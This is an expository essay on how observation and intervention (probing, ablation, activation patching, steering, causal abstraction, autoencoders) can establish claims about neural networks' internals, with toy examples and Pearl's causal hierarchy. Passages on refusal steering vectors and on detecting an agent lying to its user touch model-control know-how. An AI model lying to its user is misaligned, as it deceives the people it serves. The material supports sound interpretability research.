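# What observation and intervention can each establish about the inside of a neural network

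## What it means to observe, perturb or edit a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that no person chose. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the program does well on examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to recover the learned computation that leads from an input to an output.

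The oldest way to study the inside of a neural network is to observe it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of the subject in 1986, when David Rumelhart and his colleagues published an analysis of the training algorithm backpropagation. They examined the internal values of their small network one by one to see whether it solved the task as a person would. Networks soon grew too large for that. Around 2017, researchers also began changing internal values, for instance by forcing single units on or off, and the practice spread widely after 2020.

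A researcher can record what happens inside a network, change its input, or edit its internal values and watch the output. Researchers disagree about how much each method can establish. Some hold that only intervention shows what a network uses, while others reply that observation is sometimes enough. Two further worries are that a successful intervention still fits many different explanations, and that an edited network may no longer behave like the original.

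### Layers, activations and weights

A network takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for the input at hand. That number is the unit's activation. In the standard design, which Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, sets out in full, a layer computes its activations from those of the layer before:

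a′ = σ(Wa + b)

Here a is the list of incoming activations and a′ is the list of outgoing ones. W is a table of weights, one for each connection between an incoming and an outgoing unit, and b is a list of constants. The function σ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

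Most language models are transformers, which have a more elaborate layout but also consist of weights and activations. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes two outputs from the stream and adds them to it. Attention heads produce one output by carrying information from one position in the text to another. A small network of the kind just described produces the other, working on each position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the original input plus everything the layers so far have added.

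### Five kinds of access

The least access a researcher can have is to a set of outputs on inputs that somebody else chose. For example, someone investigating an accident may have only the saved conversations with a chatbot.

Researchers can learn more when they choose the inputs, for example by asking a question, changing one word and asking again. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in a single respect, as a standard technique for this. Choosing an input is already an intervention, since the researcher sets a value by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. But everything inside the network still follows from the input in the usual way, and the network's outputs alone don't fully determine how it produced them. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models can behave identically even though one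 relies on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut.

With the third kind of access, a researcher can record activations while the network runs. Recording doesn't change the computation, so it is observation in the strict sense. Researchers usually interpret the recordings with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations. To probe for whether a word is a noun, for example, a researcher runs thousands of labelled words through the network, saves the activations at one layer, fits a logistic regression that predicts the label, and measures its accuracy on held-out words. The classifier should be small because a powerful one might learn to compute the property itself. Bereska and Gavves warn that a probe's score can reflect its own learning capacity more than the contents of the activations. If a small probe succeeds,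 the property is decodable from that layer.

The fourth kind of access is the ability to edit activations in the middle of a run, and the fifth is possession of the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them also has the other kinds of access, because they can run the network themselves and record or change whatever they like. A company can also let outsiders record and edit activations through a remote interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss this arrangement, which they call structured access, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

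Policy writers use coarser labels. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations or the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, and white-box access includes the ability to change internal states. "Grey-box" is used less consistently than "black-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration but none of its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations.

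### Ways of editing an activation

An intervention on an internal value replaces the number that a unit would have produced and lets the later layers compute as usual. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses the notation do(Z = z′) from causal inference, which means that the variable Z is set to z′ regardless of its usual causes.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that answers "true" when its output is above zero and "false" otherwise. On one input, its two hidden units, which are between the input and output, have the values −0.34 and 0.94. The output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Manually setting the first unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true". The unit and the output both increase by 1.68.

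Ablation is an edit that removes a component's contribution. Because the component must still have some value, the researcher has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation gives it the value it had on some other input, which the researcher may pick at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. For example, a unit that stays close to 5 on every input carries almost no information, but setting it to 0 may disrupt everything downstream. Mean ablation would barely change it. All three methods are what *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls "total" ablations, because the replacement value does not depend on the current input and the component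 therefore keeps no information about that input.

Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with the activation from another, carefully chosen input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts and three runs. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher inserts the saved Eiffel Tower activation at one layer and one position in the text. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. If it stays at "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists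 other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

A common way to put a number on the result is the recovery score, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines as follows. Choose some measure of the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". Then

recovery = (patched run − unpatched run) / (donor run − unpatched run)

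where the donor run is the one that supplied the activation, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. A score of 0 means that the patch brought back none of the donor's behaviour, and 1 means that it brought back all of it.

Steering adds something to an activation instead of replacing it. The researcher picks a direction v, called a steering vector. For example, v can be the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the steered activation as h + αv, where h is the original activation and the number α sets the strength. If the model refuses more often as α grows, v gives some control over refusal.

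Researchers often use edits to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they hold responsible for a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known one in a small two-layer transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds a trace of the B before it. A second head, working at the final B, attends to the position of C because of that trace and raises the score of C as the next token. Ablating heads of the second kind damages the behaviour, which is part of the evidence for this account.

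### A program with nothing hidden

Most sciences intervene because they do not know the mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives examples from biology: drugs that target one receptor, light that controls genetically modified neurons, and animals that lack a certain gene. The experimenter makes the change and observes what the organism does.

A neural network is an unusual object of study because its complete causal structure is stored in a file. Asiaee writes a small network as a causal model with three equations, H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1) and Y = f3(H2), and notes that it contains no randomness. The input and the edit therefore determine every activation and the output. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on different days because software draws each word at random from the probabilities that the network computes. Zeroing or patching a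 unit amounts to replacing one equation with another, so anyone with the weights can compute the effect of any edit to any units on any input by running the network.

The wiring of a neural network is already known because engineers specified the architecture. Bleher remarks that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces that architecture.

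The higher-level description remains uncertain. Claims such as "the model represents honesty here" and "this circuit does it" are not about individual weights, so nobody can look them up in the file. Mueller and colleagues grant that a network's computation graph is the full causal graph of its behaviour, but it is too large to interpret, so researchers look for a smaller graph that keeps only the parts that matter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* similarly argues that one could in principle write out a language model as a single gigantic function, but the result would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context.

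We can compute any single edit, but not necessarily all of them. Bleher counts the candidate relations between pairs of non-overlapping groups of neurons and finds that the number grows as 3ⁿ for n neurons, which is about 3.5 billion for twenty neurons.

Size is only part of the problem. Bleher also built networks by hand, with computations that are known exactly, to sort points in the plane into the four quadrants. In one of them, the first layer has four units, which respond to x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. Whether a unit stands for one feature or a mixture depends on the choice of axes. With the original axes, each of these units stands for one feature, and a unit computing ReLU(x + y) would mix two. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, x + y lies along a single axis and x and y are the mixtures, even though the weights are the same. Bleher concludes, "Any assignment of semantics is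 necessarily ours." That seems right about names, but some descriptions are still better than others, because a description of a mechanism usually implies something about what edits will do, and editing the network can show that it is wrong.

### Four networks that look the same

Identifiability concerns how much a body of evidence rules out, and the terms used here come from Joshi and colleagues. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if one could compute it exactly. One example is the accuracy with which a probe can predict a property. Another is the change in the output after an edit, which is on a higher rung of what Judea Pearl calls the causal ladder. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable when it has the same value under every hypothesis consistent with the evidence.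 Sometimes the evidence fixes a quantity only up to an equivalence class, meaning that it establishes which class is correct but not which member.

All of this depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. A researcher who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up can't tell them apart, but one who has a magnet can.

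The same thing can happen in a network with two hidden units. Let the input x be either −1 or +1, and let both hidden units, h1 and h2, equal x. Four networks share this first layer but compute the output differently. In the last two columns of the table, the researcher patches h1 with its value from the other input and leaves h2 alone.

| Network | Output | x = −1, no edit | x = +1, no edit | x = −1, h1 patched to +1 | x = +1, h1 patched to −1 |
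|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | h2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | (h1 + h2)/2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | max(h1, h2) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Without editing the networks, an observer cannot tell A, B, C and D apart, even by recording every activation. There are only two possible inputs, and for each one, h1, h2 and the output are the same in all four networks, so neither choosing the inputs nor collecting more data helps. A probe on h1 would predict x perfectly in all four, including B, where h1 has no effect on the output.

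Patching h1 to +1 at x = −1 gives an output of +1 in A and D, −1 in B and 0 in C, which splits the networks into the classes {A, D}, {B} and {C}. Whether h1 can affect the output is identifiable from this patch alone, because the output changes in A, C and D but not in B. If the patched output was +1, whether h1 alone decides the output is not yet identifiable, because A and D differ on that. The second patch, at x = +1, separates A from D, so each network now has a unique pair of patched outputs.

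Network D's recovery score depends on the direction of the patch. It is 1 when the patch carries +1 into the run on −1, and 0 when the patch carries −1 into the run on +1. A +1 in h1 is therefore sufficient for an output of +1 but not necessary, since h2 can supply it too. Bereska and Gavves describe this pattern for components that combine like a logical OR, where patching in one direction shows which activations are sufficient and patching in the other shows which are necessary. Joshi and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda with the advice to test for both. Reporting only the mean of the two directions would put C and D back into one equivalence class, because D scores 1 and 0, C scores one half both times, and the mean is one half for each.

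Other edits can also distinguish the networks, though not always on a single input. The average of h1 over the two inputs is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. Ablating h1 in A, B, C and D gives outputs of 0, −1, −½ and 0 at x = −1, and 0, +1, +½ and +1 at x = +1. As with patching, A and D match at x = −1 and B and D match at x = +1, so both inputs are needed to tell all four apart. Steering h1 upwards by α = 1 raises the output by 1 in A and D, by ½ in C and not at all in B. Steering it downwards by the same amount lowers the output in A but doesn't change it in D.

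Someone with the weights would not need any of this, because they could read the four formulas directly. The formula for a network with billions of weights is just as available, but it is much less helpful.

The patches worked by making h1 and h2 disagree, which neither natural input does, and researchers disagree about whether behaviour in such a state is evidence about behaviour in the normal one. The patches also distinguished only the four networks in the table. A fifth network that outputs h1 cubed would match network A on both inputs and under every patch that uses recorded values, because (−1)³ = −1 and 1³ = 1. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to set h1 to a value such as 2, which no input produces in either network. Network A would then output 2, and the fifth network would output 8.

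## The case that only intervention shows what a network uses

When most researchers say that a network uses a piece of information, they seem to mean that its output would have been different if the information had been different. The case for intervention rests on this definition. A recording contains only what happened, so it can show that an activation and an output go together, but not that the output depends on the activation. For example, a probe reads the input perfectly from h1 in network B, even though h1 has no effect on anything.

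Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this complaint about the language research of their day in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They argued that a probe measures a correlation between activations and some property, which the activations may carry by coincidence, and that tests of behaviour examine a network's predictions but rarely connect them to anything inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says more bluntly that observational tools find correlations, while patching permits "definitive causal claims".

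More data would not solve this problem. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. As Joshi and colleagues point out, an earlier layer might encode a different concept that influences both those activations and the refusal by separate routes. The activations would then predict refusal very well on every prompt, but editing them would not change whether the model refuses.

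There is also a philosophical argument. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat explaining an outcome as finding what made the difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. On that account, correlations alone don't explain an outcome, however many there are.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's causal ladder ranks questions by what is needed to answer them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the ladder formally. It starts with a structural causal model, which consists of background variables determined outside the model, internal variables, a function for computing each internal variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant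 x.

The associational rung contains quantities such as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where X is observed to equal x. The interventional rung contains quantities such as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if one sets X to x. The counterfactual rung contains quantities such as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

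Their medical example shows how much observed outcomes can differ from the effects of intervening. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only they can show a certain symptom. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from the rest. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. Among the treated, 74% survive, against 32% of the untreated, which makes the drug look effective. But the treated patients do well because most of them are resistant. Survival would be 25% if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

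The counterfactual question is about particular people. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have survived if they had taken the drug. The structural model yields this number, but no trial could measure it, because nobody can observe how those same patients would have fared with the drug.

### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the models for which any rung collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. A higher rung collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher. If the interventional rung collapsed to the associational one, correlations would be enough to work out the effect of any action.

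"Almost never" therefore means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. Such models still exist, just as one half lies between 0 and 1 even though a number drawn at random from that range has zero probability of being exactly one half. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a counterpart that doesn't rely on probability. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which means a set that is negligible in the topological sense.

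For any model, Bareinboim and colleagues show how to build a second model with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions, so observational probabilities alone never determine those effects. If the variables in the original model influence one another, the second model can replace those influences with a single hidden cause that produces all the correlations. If they don't, the second model can add an influence that leaves no trace in the observations.

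Experiments can't always show what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Suppose one coin flip decides whether a patient is treated, and recovery depends on a second. In one model, the second coin alone decides who recovers. In the other, a patient whose second coin lands heads recovers only if treated, and one whose coin lands tails recovers only if untreated. Under both models, half of the patients in each arm of a trial recover. But a treated patient who died would also have died without the treatment under the first model, and would have lived without it under the second.

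A more flexible model does not close these gaps. *The Causal-Neural Connection*, by Xia, Lee and colleagues, proves a version of the theorem for neural networks that learn to imitate another system. Such a network can match every observation of the system and still wrongly predict the effects of intervening on it. The same concern would apply if a researcher trained one network to reproduce another's recorded activations and then experimented on the copy.

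Bareinboim and colleagues say that observations can still often support causal conclusions when combined with additional assumptions, for example about which variables can influence which. The theorem rules out drawing such conclusions from observational data alone.

### When the mechanism is on file

The theorem concerns inference from data to an unknown mechanism, but someone with a network's weights already has the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues grant that a fully specified model makes every quantity on every rung computable, and they suggest that specifying one may be feasible in Newtonian mechanics. It is even more clearly feasible for a trained network. The theorem therefore supports the case for intervention when a researcher has only recordings of the network, but not when they have its weights.

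Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal as follows.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
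| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change in the activations would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

They place activation patching on the interventional rung of Pearl's causal ladder and argue that counterfactual claims need more. Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions behind the actual event, action makes the change, and prediction runs the model forward with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the action and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. Most counterfactual claims in interpretability would then be interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

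This seems too strict for a single pass through a network. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model would have produced on the Eiffel Tower prompt if layer 5 had held its values from the Colosseum prompt. The only background condition is the input, which the researcher has, so abduction is trivial. The action is the patch, and prediction is the rest of the forward pass. The counterfactual output on input x₀ is therefore the output under do(x = x₀, h = h′), where h′ is the patched activation.

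Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example of this situation, in which X is a coin flip and Y copies X, and show that the counterfactual rung collapses to the interventional one. Vig and colleagues observe that their framework avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can see the same patient both with and without a drug, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network as often as needed. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, says that computing counterfactuals requires a functional or structural model. A network's weights are such a model. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two appear always to coincide for the raw activations of one deterministic pass.

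Their caution still matters in practice because researchers mostly report averages rather than results for a single pass. Asiaee stresses that a recovery score is an average over whatever population of tests the researcher chose. An average can hide opposite effects on individual prompts, as the trial with two coins hid opposite effects on patients. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the result for every prompt. Random sampling also adds a background condition, so to ask what a chatbot's whole reply would have been, they have to save the random draws that selected its words and reuse them.

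A bigger difficulty is that the interesting counterfactuals concern concepts, such as "Had the model not taken the request to be harmful, it would have complied". The patch changes a vector, but this doesn't establish that the vector represents perceived harm.

The forward pass determines what the vector does, but the link between the vector and the concept still has to be tested. The methods below are attempts to test it.

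### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through one component. Vig and colleagues borrow the idea from medicine. If a drug causes headaches and patients treat them with aspirin, which also affects the disease, then the drug has both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

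In their example, they gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a 3.1% probability of being the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To separate the direct and indirect effects, the researcher picks a neuron and does two more runs. For the direct effect, the prompt says "man" but the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, the prompt says "nurse" but the neuron gets the value it had for "man", which is an activation patch. A neuron with a large indirect effect carries much of the bias.

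Vig and colleagues found that a small share of the components carried most of the effect, and that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. The second result surprised them, because effects need not add up in a nonlinear system. Networks C and D, two of the four small networks with hidden units h1 and h2, show why. In both, changing x from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2. With h1 as the mediator and effects measured as differences rather than ratios, the direct and indirect effects in network C are both 1, which add up to the total because C averages its units. Network D takes the maximum of its units, so either unit alone can raise the output by 2. Each effect is therefore 2, and their sum is twice the total.

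Patching every component takes at least one forward pass per component. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers reduce the compute needed by estimating the effects from gradients and then checking the most promising components with exact patches.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Mediation analysis can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, proposes which activations correspond to each of its variables, and checks whether matching interventions have matching results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* states the condition as

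τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and I ← i sets some activations I to the values i. The alignment map τ translates the network's values and interventions into the algorithm's. In a perfect match, editing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the edit and applying it to the algorithm, for every input and every intervention that the map covers.

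Researchers test the condition with interchange interventions. They patch activations from a source input into the network's run on a base input and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The small network with hidden values −0.34 and 0.94 is a useful test case. It computes logical AND: for inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, it answers "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden units are

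h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. A natural hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap h₁. The algorithm now has "true" for both inputs, so it answers "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The output is −0.26, so the network answers "false", and the hypothesis fails.

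This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source on which swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

The hypothesis was nearly right but used the wrong axes. If one rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals x₁ and the second equals x₂. Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes its swaps in rotated coordinates of this kind. The patched state is

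h* = R⁻¹[P R h(source) + (I − P) R h(base)]

where R is the rotation, I is now the identity matrix, and P keeps the coordinates that stand for the chosen variable and sets the others to zero. The formula rotates both states, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the remainder from the base, and rotates the result back. In the example, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates back to hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm requires.

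In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. The program draws base and source inputs, makes the swap under its current rotation, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay fixed.

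In the paper's first test, a network received four items w, x, y and z, and the task was to determine whether "w equals x" had the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS aligned the network with an algorithm that computes the two equalities first, with 100% IIA. In the second test, a language model received pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, and the task was to determine whether one sentence entailed the other. DAS again reached 100% IIA, this time for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

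On closer inspection, the representation in the sentence task split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. At that point, the network was storing the two words but not yet the relation between them. The equality representations did not split in this way. The label for the sentence task was therefore misleading despite the perfect score, and the risk of such a mistake grows when the search may use alignment maps more flexible than a rotation.

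Careful defenders of intervention put little weight on any single result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment, describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

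### How far published claims go beyond their evidence

Joshi and colleagues checked whether interpretability papers follow these distinctions. They ranked 186 claims from 50 papers in two ways, by the rung the method can reach and by the rung the wording implies. They counted "is decodable from" as associational, "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically because a patching result was described as a mechanism, and two rungs for 23, where researchers had only observed the network but wrote that it "encodes" or "represents" something. The problem was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

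The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original scoring with human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers. When seven models scored all the claims again under fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Agreement on the strength of the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also scored hedged claims, such as "may encode", as if they were unhedged. Not counting gaps that rest only on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

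The scoring also depends on a debatable reading of the word "encodes". The codebook ranks it as counterfactual, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If a patch on one prompt already answers a counterfactual question, many of the one-rung gaps are about something else, such as whether the circuit is unique or the result will generalise. The 23 two-rung gaps, about 12% of the claims, are the clearest cases of the mistake interventionists warn about, in which a researcher claims to show what a network uses after only observing it.

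## The case that observation can be enough

Some questions about the inside of a network don't concern what the network uses. One is which direction in the activations corresponds to the language of a text. Theorists have proved that sufficiently varied recordings can replace an experiment for questions of this sort. Another is whether an agent is lying to its user right now, for which engineers only need a signal that predicts the lie. Some interpretability researchers would also rather judge a method by its success at a useful task than by the kind of evidence behind it.

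### Why unstructured data is not enough

Suppose a researcher has a large collection of unlabelled activations and believes that a few underlying quantities, or latent variables, produced them. The researcher can look for these variables with an autoencoder, which consists of two functions. The encoder r turns each data point x into a short list of coordinates, and the decoder q rebuilds x from the list. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖².

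A low reconstruction error doesn't determine the coordinates, as Joshi and colleagues explain in a footnote to their position paper on causality. For any invertible function a, replacing the encoder r with a⁻¹ ∘ r and the decoder q with q ∘ a leaves the reconstruction of every x unchanged, because a and its inverse cancel. If the old coordinates were the loudness of speech and of music in a recording, each new coordinate can be a blend of the two.

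Requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent is not always enough to identify them. If s and m are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, the same is true of (s + m)/√2 and (s − m)/√2, and no amount of data can distinguish the two pairs. Joshi and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the general result that nobody can recover latent variables from unlabelled data without further structure.

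Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for studying language models, add a constraint by penalising non-zero coordinates during training. An SAE usually has many more coordinates than the activation has entries, but the penalty makes it describe each activation as a sum of only a few directions. This rules out many coordinates that blend separate features. If some clips contain only speech and others only music, two coordinates that each blend speech and music are less sparse than separate ones, because both are non-zero on every clip. However, several sparse descriptions can fit about equally well, so sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that the SAE's description is the right one. Readable labels don't guarantee it either, since automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

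### Pairs of texts that differ in a few respects

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply sparsity to differences between activations. They pair two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and subtract one text's final-layer activation from the other's. These texts each involve about five concepts, but only three change. Nobody has to label the changes, and the pairs can be drawn at random from an ordinary dataset.

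Their theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The activation z is a linear function of the concepts c, so z = Ac for some matrix A.
2. Different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in the activation. This requires at least as many activation entries as there are varying concepts.
3. The changes in the data span every direction in concept space, so no concept's change is always a fixed combination of the others.
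4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it alone include, between them, changes in all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

Under the first three assumptions, an autoencoder that perfectly reconstructs the differences recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear blend. Adding the fourth assumption and limiting the average number of non-zero coordinates to its true value removes the blend. The order of the concepts and the scale of each remain unknown.

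A case with two concepts shows why the fourth assumption matters. Suppose some pairs differ only in language, by an amount a, and others differ only in grammatical gender, by b. The changes are (a, 0) and (0, b), each with one non-zero entry. In the blended coordinates "sum" and "difference", they become (a, a) and (b, −b), which are less sparse, so the limit rules out the blend. If language and gender always changed together, the changes would be (a, b), which already has two non-zero entries, and the blend would be just as sparse.

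Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested shift autoencoders on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Their score is 1 when each learned coordinate follows one labelled concept perfectly. On word pairs that each differed in only one of two correlated concepts, shift autoencoders scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a ready-made SAE and 0.77 for linear probes, which had the labels. The advantage mostly shrank on more realistic text. For refusal, shift autoencoders scored 0.62, the ready-made SAE 0.61 and probes 0.90. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary, which the researchers did not know here. The experiments used many more coordinates than there were varying concepts, and in a separate test, extra coordinates lowered the score substantially but improved steering.

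### Data from several environments

The linear assumption is strong. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) avoid it in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* by using several datasets instead of pairs.

Let V1 be the altitude of a weather station and V2 its temperature, which depends partly on altitude. The researcher sees only photographs X = f(V1, V2), where f is unknown. The researcher can't identify the two variables from one set of photographs. Someone could replace temperature with its deviation from what altitude predicts, treat altitude and this deviation as unconnected, and explain the photographs equally well.

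The theorem requires three datasets. One comes from the ordinary situation. In another, something has changed the distribution of altitudes, and in the third, something has set the temperatures without regard to altitude, perhaps with heaters. The researcher must know which dataset is the ordinary one but not which of the others is which. The remaining assumptions are as follows:

- The function f is the same throughout and is smooth, with a smooth inverse.
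- Each intervention is "perfect", meaning that it removes any influence of the other variable on its target.
- All probability densities are smooth and positive everywhere.
- The ratio of a variable's new density to its old one is never flat as that variable changes.
- No influence is hidden by an exact cancellation.
- The old and new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other.

One step of the proof shows how a second dataset helps. Compare how common a photograph x is in the altitude dataset, p̃(x), with how common it is in the ordinary one, p(x). Because f distorts the densities in the same way in both, its effect cancels:

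p̃(x) / p(x) = p̃₁(v₁) / p₁(v₁)

The right-hand side depends only on altitude, and since it is never flat, it always rises or always falls as altitude increases. The researcher can therefore use the ratio to measure altitude, though on an unfamiliar scale, without knowing f. Recovering temperature is harder because its ordinary distribution depends on altitude, and this step of the proof requires a perfect intervention.

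The result identifies both variables and whether one influences the other, but each variable only up to a smooth, invertible change of scale. If neither influences the other, their order is arbitrary too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no interventional data of this kind can remove these ambiguities, so nobody can predict the exact outcome of an intervention from the recovered variables. The strength of the influence between them, measured in information terms, is still the same in every equivalent solution. For more than two variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable and knowledge of which datasets share a target. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, prove a related result about recovering the causal graph, which requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable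 and doesn't assume that the number of variables is known.

In these theorems, "intervention" means a change to the world that generated the data, such as heating the weather stations, rather than an edit to a network. A researcher who runs a network on all three sets of photographs and records its activations is only observing the network. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the additional datasets contain the results of experiments on the world.

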